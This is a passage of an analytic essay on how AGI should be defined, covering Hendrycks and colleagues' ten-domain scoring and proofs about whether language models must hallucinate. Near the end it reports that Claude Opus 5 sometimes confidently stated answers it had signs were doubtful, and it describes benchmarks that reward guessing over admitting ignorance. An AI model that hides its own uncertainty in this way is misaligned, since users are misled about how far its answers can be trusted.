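The scheme treats mistakes less consistently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues answered that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. But they also expected that an AGI would "probably not" have to pass 100% of the tasks in a future benchmark, because individual people are inconsistent too and are still generally intelligent. That argument is fair for a gap in some obscure skill, but not for mistakes that a person of the same ability would never make. The image generator DALL-E 2 made such mistakes, putting the wrong number of fingers on hands. Morris and colleagues still rated it Expert because it drew better than most people can, and they counted the mistakes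 only as a reason not to rate it Virtuoso.

The scheme does include part of the milder reliability standard. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to test whether a system asks for help at the right times, which requires good calibration.

The percentages make the levels look more exact than they are. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, and they called their placement of examples approximate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected to the scheme because it classes every system as either narrow or general, with nothing between. They proposed five levels of generality instead, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

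### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supplied the list of tasks that the levels lacked. Under their definition, an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They based the list on psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, and in particular on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which most major intelligence tests are now based on.

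Psychologists built the CHC model by giving many people many different tests and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, someone who remembers long strings of digits usually also remembers long lists of words, so one underlying ability probably explains both. The model has three layers, with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing above them, and general intelligence, the g factor, at the top. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, one standard version lists 16 broad abilities, of which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors.

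Each of their ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
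| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate recall | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |

The GPT-5 column correctly adds up to 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). The GPT-4 column adds up to 27.

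These totals depend heavily on the equal weights. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which it could learn from text, but only 28 of the other 70 (40%). Someone who cared mainly about office work could reasonably weight the domains so that GPT-5 scored far above 57. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable and that a single total can mislead, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

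GPT-5 is now an old model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two scores, so there is no official total for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude models of that year. Anyone can grade a newer system, because the definition consists of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but it also means two graders could give the same model different scores.

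### How hallucination and memory count

Long-term memory retrieval is worth 10 points, 4 for avoiding hallucination and 6 for fluency, such as quickly naming many uses for a pencil. One example of a hallucination question asks for the key strategy with which Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign. To earn the 4 points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, without searching the internet. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 0 of the 4.

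AGI requires a total of 100, so a model that often invents facts cannot qualify, however well it does elsewhere. The definition therefore contains a reliability standard of the milder kind. If the rate is the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly, a cautious person who knew few of the answers could pass by admitting ignorance. A machine that declined every question could also pass, though it would lose points for general knowledge.

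The 4-point penalty is still small for a fault that can make a system unsafe to use without checking. A model that hallucinated constantly could score 96. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5 did. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests this, though that benchmark has different questions and calculates the rate differently. Hendrycks and colleagues score hallucination under retrieval, which implies that it is a failure to recall accurately and not a normal by-product of drawing conclusions about unfamiliar cases. Researchers disagree about why models hallucinate, so the classification is convenient but isn't evidence about the cause.

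Learning matters most in the domain of long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. The tests take place in a new session, usually after two days of other experiences, with external tools switched off. In one, a system must remember a phone number. In another, it learns an invented cipher and must use it two days later when given only its name. A user might also ask it to always use the Oxford comma and check a week later whether it still does. People largely learn this way at work, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare a model that cannot to a person with amnesia, who has to be told everything again each time.

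Another 5 points, under on-the-spot reasoning, are for quicker learning. Finding a rule from examples, as in Chollet's ARC puzzles, is worth 4 points, and GPT-5 scored 2. Working out how to sort cards when told only "right" or "wrong" is worth 1, and GPT-5 scored 0. So 15 of the 100 points depend directly on learning, but none of them take into account how much data a system needed beforehand, which Chollet's formula would count against it.

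Hendrycks and colleagues disallow tools because they think tools hide weaknesses. A developer can make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) and pasting in everything it needs to know. A model that recalls facts badly can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they take a lot of computing power and break down when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience.

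This rule is sensible for a memory test, which people also take without notes. It is less sensible as part of a definition of what a machine can do, because nobody has a clear principle for deciding which parts of a machine are its mind and which are its notebook. A file that a model writes and rereads could be either. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the follow-up to Google DeepMind's levels, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and propose testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that this can make a system seem more intelligent because of its tools, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

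### Hassabis on consistency

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has set a condition for AGI that is closer to a reliability standard than anything in the company's published levels. At Google's I/O conference on 20 May 2025, he said that an AGI would have to be "much more consistent across the board than it is today", according to VentureBeat. He thought that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious hole in it, whereas one person could find a hole in current systems within minutes.

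Hassabis gave a fuller version in an interview released on 23 July 2025 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He suggests testing a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred of the world's best experts "a month or two" to look for an obvious flaw. If they found none, he would be fairly confident that the system was fully general. This differs slightly from the May version, in which the experts eventually find a flaw.

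Both versions concern elementary failures that are easy to find, so a wrong guess about a hard question would not count against the system. According to Firstpost, he complained on another podcast that Google's models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make simple mistakes in high-school mathematics. He said that it should not be so easy for an average person to find "a trivial flaw in the system."

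Fridman objected that people have obvious limits too. Hassabis did not really answer this. He agreed that one should also look for great achievements, such as discovering relativity from only what people had written up to 1900, and then repeated that the system should have no holes.

The olympiad example suggests a better answer. Someone who has never studied Finnish has a gap in their knowledge, but not an inconsistency. A mathematician who can solve olympiad problems will rarely fail at school algebra, except through a slip they would notice if asked to check. If a machine solves olympiad problems but repeatedly fails at school algebra, its olympiad success is weaker evidence of ability than the same success would be in a person. On this reading, Hassabis is asking that a machine's successes be as good evidence of ability as a person's, not that machines be free of human faults. That is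 reasonable if people are going to rely on the system.

The requirement is still hard to apply. "Obvious" means obvious to people, so it excludes failures that no human would think to look for but might include harmless oddities that everyone notices. The result also depends on how hard the experts try. Hassabis also did not think that passing the first part, the long list of ordinary tasks, was enough. At the I/O conference he described AGI as what the human brain's architecture can do, including the work of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie, which is a far higher standard than matching a well-educated adult.

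He did not relax this standard over the following months. At Davos in January 2026, he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). According to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, he told the AI summit in New Delhi that these systems still lacked continual learning, long-term planning and consistency across tasks.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

Psychologists spent a century checking what intelligence tests measure in people, but nobody has done the same for machines. Aguilera Briones counts the use of psychologists' test-making as a strength of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Morris and colleagues were more cautious, warning that many psychological tests might not measure the intended ability in a computer, or anything that matters in real use.

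*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes the objection precise. Psychologists commonly assume that each test score depends on a hidden trait in the following way:

score on test i = bᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + noise

Here ξ is the trait, bᵢ is the average score of someone whose trait is zero, and λᵢ is how much the score rises with the trait. Comparing two groups fairly requires bᵢ and λᵢ to be the same for both, a condition called measurement invariance.

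Suppose that people's scores on both a vocabulary test and a reasoning test follow the rule 50 + 10ξ. A person who scores 80 on vocabulary probably has a ξ of 3 and should also score about 80 on reasoning. Suppose also that reading vast amounts of text raises a language model's intercept b for vocabulary from 50 to 80 but leaves its reasoning rule unchanged. If the model scores 80 on vocabulary, its ξ is 0 and it should score only 50 on reasoning. A psychologist who applied the human rule would overestimate its reasoning score by about 30 points.

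The evidence that this happens comes mostly from tests of personality and attitudes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes studies in which factor analysis of models' answers to personality tests produced arbitrary factors, unlike those found in people. Other results were better, and one study found high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models. Results may differ for ability tests, because their questions have right answers and a model cannot get a long sum right by adopting a certain tone.

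Hendrycks and colleagues can also reply that they test each ability separately and don't infer one from another. A model that forgets a phone number after two days has failed, whatever the cause. They advise rewording questions to catch memorized answers, and they usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. I think this justifies the list of tasks but gives up most of the benefit of the CHC model. In people, a good vocabulary score predicts other abilities, whereas GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. Without that kind of prediction, the century of research behind the list supports only its thoughtful selection of tasks.

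### A list of abilities drawn from people

The CHC model describes how people differ from one another, so it contains only abilities that people have. A system gets no credit for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, but it gets part of a point for judging which of two musical notes is higher. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. Burnell and colleagues go further, saying it is likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to machines and that machines will have cognitive processes that people lack.

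Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a definition has to be based on humans because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. That justifies starting with people, but it doesn't show that a different kind of mind would need the same ten abilities. The definition is easier to defend as an account of human-level AI, which is how they describe it, than as an account of general intelligence as such.

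They do not copy human weaknesses, however. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and most people slow down when the word names another colour. A system passes if the delay is under 90 milliseconds, so a machine with no delay passes.

Adding the domain scores together also lets strength in one domain hide failure in another. A system with no lasting memory could score 90. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares several ways of combining the scores, on the grounds that an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole. Under the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 falls from 57 to 0 because one of its scores is 0. That is too harsh, since GPT-4 also gets 0, which hides all the progress between the two models. Listing all ten scores shows both the failures and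 the progress.

### A standard that most adults would fail

The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* criticizes the many definitions that require a machine to do anything that any human can do. No single person can do all of that, so every human would fail the test, even though humans are the standard example of general intelligence. The essay argues that a definition should include at least the average human, and that a stricter one makes AGI seem further away than it is.

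Hassabis's appeal to Einstein and Mozart is easy to criticize for setting a standard that most people could not meet. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues sets a more modest standard but is open to the same criticism. They concede that a score of 100 describes someone who has mastered every domain, which goes beyond having a college degree. One memory test requires recalling a set of 10 to 20 words two days later with at least 90% accuracy, which few graduates could do without practice. The visual domain includes generating a short video of somebody typing, which hardly any graduates could do.

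Even a standard based on average performance excludes most people if it applies to every ability at once. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They write that a system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median in all ten.

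If the ten faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median in all of them would be (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024. But human abilities are positively correlated, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in 11. One can produce such scores by giving each person eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve and subtracting the eleventh from each of the other ten. The median result is zero, so a person is above the median in all ten only if their eleventh number is the smallest, which happens for one person in 11.

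One commenter on the essay replies that humanity's most interesting achievements come from abilities that most people lack, and that writers who warned about AGI had those abilities in mind. The essay's response is to use a different word, superintelligence, for a machine that can do whatever the best people can. Another commenter suggests comparing a machine with the median person after a month of training at each task, which would avoid unfairly testing people on skills they never had a chance to learn.

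That response is right about the word "general", because a person who cannot write a symphony or a computer program is still generally intelligent. But a definition can set a standard for machines without being a test of which people are intelligent. An employer or a government may care more about whether a system could do most skilled work than about whether it resembles an average adult. The levels of Morris and colleagues allow for both purposes, but if the list of tasks contained enough trained skills, an ordinary adult would be rated only Emerging, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

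## Can errors be removed? Proofs and counter-arguments, 2023 to 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues award points to a system that avoids hallucination, which makes sense only if a system can avoid it. The theorem behind Turing's 1947 argument does not rule this out, because a machine can answer some questions correctly and decline the rest. Since 2023 several researchers have tried to prove that language models cannot avoid hallucination. Their proofs rest on very different assumptions, and some of the papers' titles overstate what was proved.

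### Birthdays that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Predicting well and writing truthfully are different goals. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, but a model that writes whole sentences about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and when, will nearly always make up the details. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary because no rule determines them, just as no rule determines a person's birthday.

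Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If someone picks one of the 10,000 at random and hides it, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the text never gives that person's birthday. So the next birthday statement has roughly a 20% chance of concerning a person whose birthday the model has never seen. Turing devised this method of estimating the chance of a new case from the number of cases seen only once, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

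A model that imitates the text well will therefore write about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. Birthdays follow no pattern, so it guesses the right date about once in 365 tries, and nearly all of these statements are false even though the training text contained no errors. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but it would predict new text poorly because it would assign no probability to statements about new people.

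The title sounds paradoxical because calibration usually means that a system's confidence matches how often it is right, and a well-calibrated person does not invent birthdays. Kalai and Vempala instead call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, at the same rate in real writing. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person could be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense and badly calibrated in theirs. They caution against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since later training, known as post-training, can reduce it but makes the model less calibrated in their sense.

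Their result also covers fewer errors than the title suggests. Arithmetic follows rules, so a model has no statistical reason to get it wrong. It has no statistical reason to invent academic references either, because the title of a published article usually appears in many places. Models were notorious for inventing references anyway, so some hallucinations must have other causes, such as a model being too small to store everything it read.

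Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model whose error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data.
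- |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday.
- N is the number of training examples.
- δ (delta) measures how far the model departs from calibration to the text.

With N = 10,000, the third term is 0.90, so the formula gives no minimum error rate and the 20% is only an estimate. With 100 million examples, 20 million of them singletons, the third term falls to about 0.015, and a calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model gets no more than about 20.1% wrong in that case, so the rule of thumb is nearly exact for a large body of text.

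The 2023 version was weaker because its formula subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which for birthdays is 300/364, far more than 20%. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the proof needs a further assumption, roughly that no unseen fact is much more probable than the average unseen fact. Without it, the bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training text is large enough, which for birthdays would be after a few hundred documents.

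### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues connect these errors with a simpler task, in which a system only judges whether a statement is valid. Half the statements in the task come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can do the task by accepting a statement when its own probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is now the total number of possible errors. Then

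error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that passes this threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof covers the two ways a model can misjudge a statement. The first is accepting a false one. Each accepted statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts 10% of all the errors must write false statements at least 10% of the time. The second is rejecting a true one. If the rejected true statements make up 30% of the training text, calibration requires about 30% of the model's output to be rejected statements. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding the two failures gives the formula, and the factor of 2 appears because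 errors and valid statements each make up half of the judging task.

If a birthday is missing from the training text, a model can do no better than chance at judging whether a given date is correct. Its error rate in judging is then 1/2, and its error rate in writing the date is close to 1. Both rates are low for spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn. Other errors come from a poor model rather than missing information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

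### Exams that reward guessing

Post-training is meant to teach a model not to state falsehoods confidently, but it only reduces how often this happens. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist largely because of how developers test their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know".

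OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. A system that declined every question would score 0, so even the more cautious model guessed too often by that measure.

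Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the system has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, but that is a slip.)

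| Probability of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |

Below 75%, declining is better because it scores 0, while answering loses points on average. Without the penalty, answering is better in every row. Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the system the rule and to apply it to the main benchmarks, since developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucination.

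*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, calls this an open rubric. It also tests a simple remedy on four models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, this reduced wrong answers in every model but also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

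Stated penalties help only if a model estimates its own chances accurately. A model that considers itself 80% likely to be right when the true figure is 60% will answer, and lose 0.6 points on average each time. The right threshold also depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym matters much less than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, and few users will state a threshold in ordinary conversation. Still, the argument about incentives is convincing, and at least part of the hallucination problem results from choices that developers could change.

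Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. They describe a system that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, which refutes the claim that every question-answering system must. But nobody would call that system generally intelligent, so hallucination may still be unavoidable in more capable systems.

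### A world that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, adapt a method of proof close to Turing's. They take any list of language models that a program could generate, such as all those that finish within a certain kind of time limit, and include every stage of each model's training. They number the models and all possible questions. They define the right answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. To get infinitely many errors, they instead define the right answer to each question as one that differs from the answers of every model with the same number or a lower one. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it.

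The proof is valid, but it relies on a formal world in which the truth is defined to contradict the models' answers. It shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, but facts in the real world aren't defined that way. Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies because their formal world is part of the real one. Functions defined this way do exist, and one could ask a model to compute them, but hardly anyone does.

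Their definition also allows only one right answer to each question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that answer. This makes the result hard to apply to a system that can decline to answer.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need outside help from databases and people, because no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by internal means such as step-by-step reasoning. The advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the proof. A language model connected to a database is also a computer program, so someone could define a world that contradicts the combined system's answers.

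Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model fails on infinitely many questions but argue that this matters little. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and the rest wrong makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that it gets a user's question wrong is 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

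Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can make this probability as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The training answers must be correct, the questions must come from the same source as users' questions, and there must be enough of them. Their proof uses a program that memorizes every training question and answer and returns a blank for anything else, so the number of examples needed can be absurdly large. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters, and each further character multiplies that number by 27.

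They admit this, since they wanted only to show that the theorem of Xu and colleagues cannot explain the hallucinations people actually see. They are right about that, because the theorem would also hold for a model that erred once in a billion questions. Their own theorem doesn't show that such a model is achievable in practice. Even an error rate of one in a million would mean about a thousand wrong answers to a billion questions, and whether that is negligible depends on the questions.

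### What "I don't know" costs

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how much a system must leave unanswered to avoid ever being wrong. A system that declines every question is never wrong, so the interesting question is how many correct answers an error-free system can guarantee.

A search through all possible proofs will eventually settle any mathematical statement that a standard set of axioms proves or refutes, but it never ends for a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Imamura considers a program that must always respond, with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Using a known result in logic, he shows that if such a program is never wrong, it must answer "I don't know" to some statements that the axioms prove or refute.

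One can see why with a program D that asks the system whether the statement "D prints 0" is true. If the system answers "yes", D prints 1, and if it answers "no", D prints 0, so either answer is wrong. If it answers "I don't know", D prints 1, and the axioms refute the statement because they can prove the result of any finished computation. The system was right to decline, but the question has a provable answer.

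So a system that is allowed to decline can always avoid being wrong, but in a rich enough subject it must then miss some answers that a long enough search would find. Imamura points out that this limit does not apply to every subject. In arithmetic with addition alone, for example, a single method can settle every statement. His theorem also does not show how often a real system would have to decline, because it is a worst-case result and contains no probabilities.

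### Accurate, trusted and as capable as people

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, no system can be accurate, be trusted and reason at human level all at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving any problem that a person can provably solve.

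In the simplest version, the problem is to decide whether a program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that queries the system about whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system can never answer yes, because the program would then run for ever and the answer would be false, so the program always stops. A person who trusts the system to be accurate can prove this by the same reasoning, but the system cannot give that answer.

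As with Turing's machine M, improving the system does not help, because someone could write a new program about the improved one. The problem also arises with finite running times. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that will not finish within the limit, and someone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines. The system itself has to decline to answer unless it runs for almost T steps.

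The result depends heavily on the words "never" and "whenever". Panigrahy and Sharan relaxed "never" in one way, by considering a system that estimates the probability that a program will stop and must be within 0.25 of the true figure when it answers. The system still always declines to answer for some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%. Accepting rough probabilities instead of certain answers therefore does not remove the conflict.

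But the relaxed condition still covers every program. A system that met it for all but one program in a billion would not count as calibrated, and the theorem would place no limit on what it could do. The definition of human-level reasoning is just as strict, because a system fails it by missing a single puzzle written to defeat it.

People fail the definition as well. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, runs forever if she says yes, and stops otherwise. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot say yes, so Bob, who trusts her, can prove that the program stops. By this definition Alice does not reason at human level, because Bob can solve a problem that she can't. Someone could write a similar program about Bob.

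Bob's proof also depends on an assumption he has not proved, that Alice makes no mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan require only that he trusts her, for good reasons or bad, and if she does make mistakes his proof fails. An AI system could safely answer "if I am accurate, the program stops", since the program reacts only to the plain answer "it stops". Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines, and they acknowledge that their examples are worst cases. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to define AGI as a system that is never wrong and never beaten, but it is not much of an obstacle to a system that is reliable enough to use.

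### Bowen Xu's open world

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, thinks computability is the wrong basis for explaining hallucination. He objects to defining the world to contradict the model, and illustrates the problem with a tester who asks for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester says the answer is 3. When the model learns this and answers 3, the tester says it is 4. No learner could satisfy this tester, and Xu would not call the model's answers hallucinations. He also objects that real questions have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them and enough data could in principle cover them all.

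Xu's own argument starts, like Wang's definition, from the fact that a learner's knowledge and resources are limited. He distinguishes three sources of error. First, the world may change. Someone who still thinks that the capital of China is Chang'an has what Xu calls outdated knowledge, not hallucination. Second, a system may have a false memory, an answer that conflicts with its training data. Developers can correct false memories because there are finitely many past facts to fit. Third, a system may generalize wrongly, choosing one of several conclusions that fit its experience when another is true.

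Xu argues that false generalization cannot be eliminated in an open world, where tasks are not known in advance and the future may differ from the past. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that receives food at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the farmer kills it. More days of feeding would not have corrected the turkey's expectation. Xu therefore calls hallucination a "structural byproduct of intelligence", and suggests that designers should try to make errors easier to understand and systems better at revising their beliefs.

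He rejects "I don't know" as a remedy. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2 without being told the answer. Adding a second model to check the first one's answers doesn't solve the problem either, since the checker also has to generalize to cases it has not seen.

The argument shows that no learner is guaranteed to be right about new cases. Like Turing's remarks on learning machines, it shows that a learner may err but not that it must. Over a long enough series of predictions in a changing world, though, some errors are almost certain, which is probably all Xu needs.

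It is less clear that the errors must be hallucinations. The turkey made a reasonable inference from good evidence, but an invented birthday is not an inference, since nothing in the data favors one date over another. Xu describes the harmful result of false generalization as a failure to give an answer that people could have inferred, and nobody can infer a stranger's birthday. By that description, the type of hallucination with the best mathematical explanation is neither a false memory nor a false generalization.

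His example of 1 × 2 also leaves out the option of not answering. A system can work out 1 × 2 from a rule and still decline to guess a birthday. It would need a way to determine which answers its evidence supports. It would sometimes get this wrong, but it would make far fewer false statements than a system that answers everything.

### Wrong, wrong with confidence, and unable to correct it

Much of the dispute comes from using "error" for three different things: being wrong, being wrong while sounding sure, and being unable to correct a mistake after the truth is known. Xu and colleagues' formal definition of hallucination ignores confidence, and Bowen Xu's argument is mostly about being wrong. Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with overconfidence.

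Any system that has to act on incomplete evidence will get some answers wrong, but it can usually choose how confidently to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who is unsure of a date and says "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". The vaguer answer is more likely to be true and doesn't mislead anyone about how much the speaker knows. Researchers have found signals inside language models, and in their answers to follow-up questions, that help predict whether a statement is true. A model therefore often has some information it could use to hedge.

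Even so, a well-calibrated system will sometimes be confidently wrong, since about one in twenty of the statements it makes with 95% confidence will be false. The milder reliability standard can allow these errors because the system has reported its uncertainty correctly. It should not allow a model that reports 95% confidence and is right half the time, and none of the theorems shows that a trained system must behave like that.

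None of the proofs identifies a mistake that developers could never correct. Developers can add a missing birthday to the training data, and Bowen Xu grants that a system can learn from each new case and stop making the corresponding error. The remaining errors are in cases it has not yet met. A released language model often cannot learn this way because its training has ended, so a user may correct it in one conversation and get the same false statement the next day. This limit comes from how developers currently build the systems, and the same weakness gave GPT-5 no points for keeping new information in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

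### Language models in 2026

The best recent scores suggest that confident falsehoods are much easier to reduce than some of the papers' titles imply. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience covers only the questions a model missed, so Gemini 4 Argon's 4% in October means that its wrong answers made up less than 4% of the whole test. To get a rate this low, the model had to decline to answer when it did not know, which the theorems do not rule out.

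However, newer models do not always decline more often. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company replaced in November 2026, declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had no access to outside sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional answers were about as likely to be wrong as right. A benchmark that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement.

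Anthropic's other reports are mixed. The company describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer that it was unsure of. The turkey's mistake came from a lack of evidence, whereas Opus 5 had some indication that its answer might be wrong and left it out. No limit on learning or computation requires a system to leave out such an indication.

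## Are human mistakes by-products of learning or plain defects?

People forget, jump to conclusions, let their beliefs sway their logic and drop digits when they add, yet they are still the usual example of general intelligence. Some researchers conclude that a machine with human-like knowledge will make similar mistakes, because the habits that cause them also make people good learners. Others see the mistakes as defects that a machine has no reason to copy. Each side may be right about different mistakes, so the question for each one is whether it comes from a habit that helps people learn.

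### Knowledge as corrected guesses

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose ideas that their observations do not prove and then test those ideas severely. The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for the facts. On this view, a form of fallibilism, any belief may turn out to be false, and people make progress by finding the false ones.

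Building on these ideas, Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, and an AGI as a machine that can create and improve such knowledge without limit. Learning means using signs of failure, such as a wrong prediction, to make a lasting change in oneself. A pocket calculator contains knowledge about sums but cannot learn, so its accuracy does not make it intelligent. Prehistoric people do count as intelligent, although they would have failed much of Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

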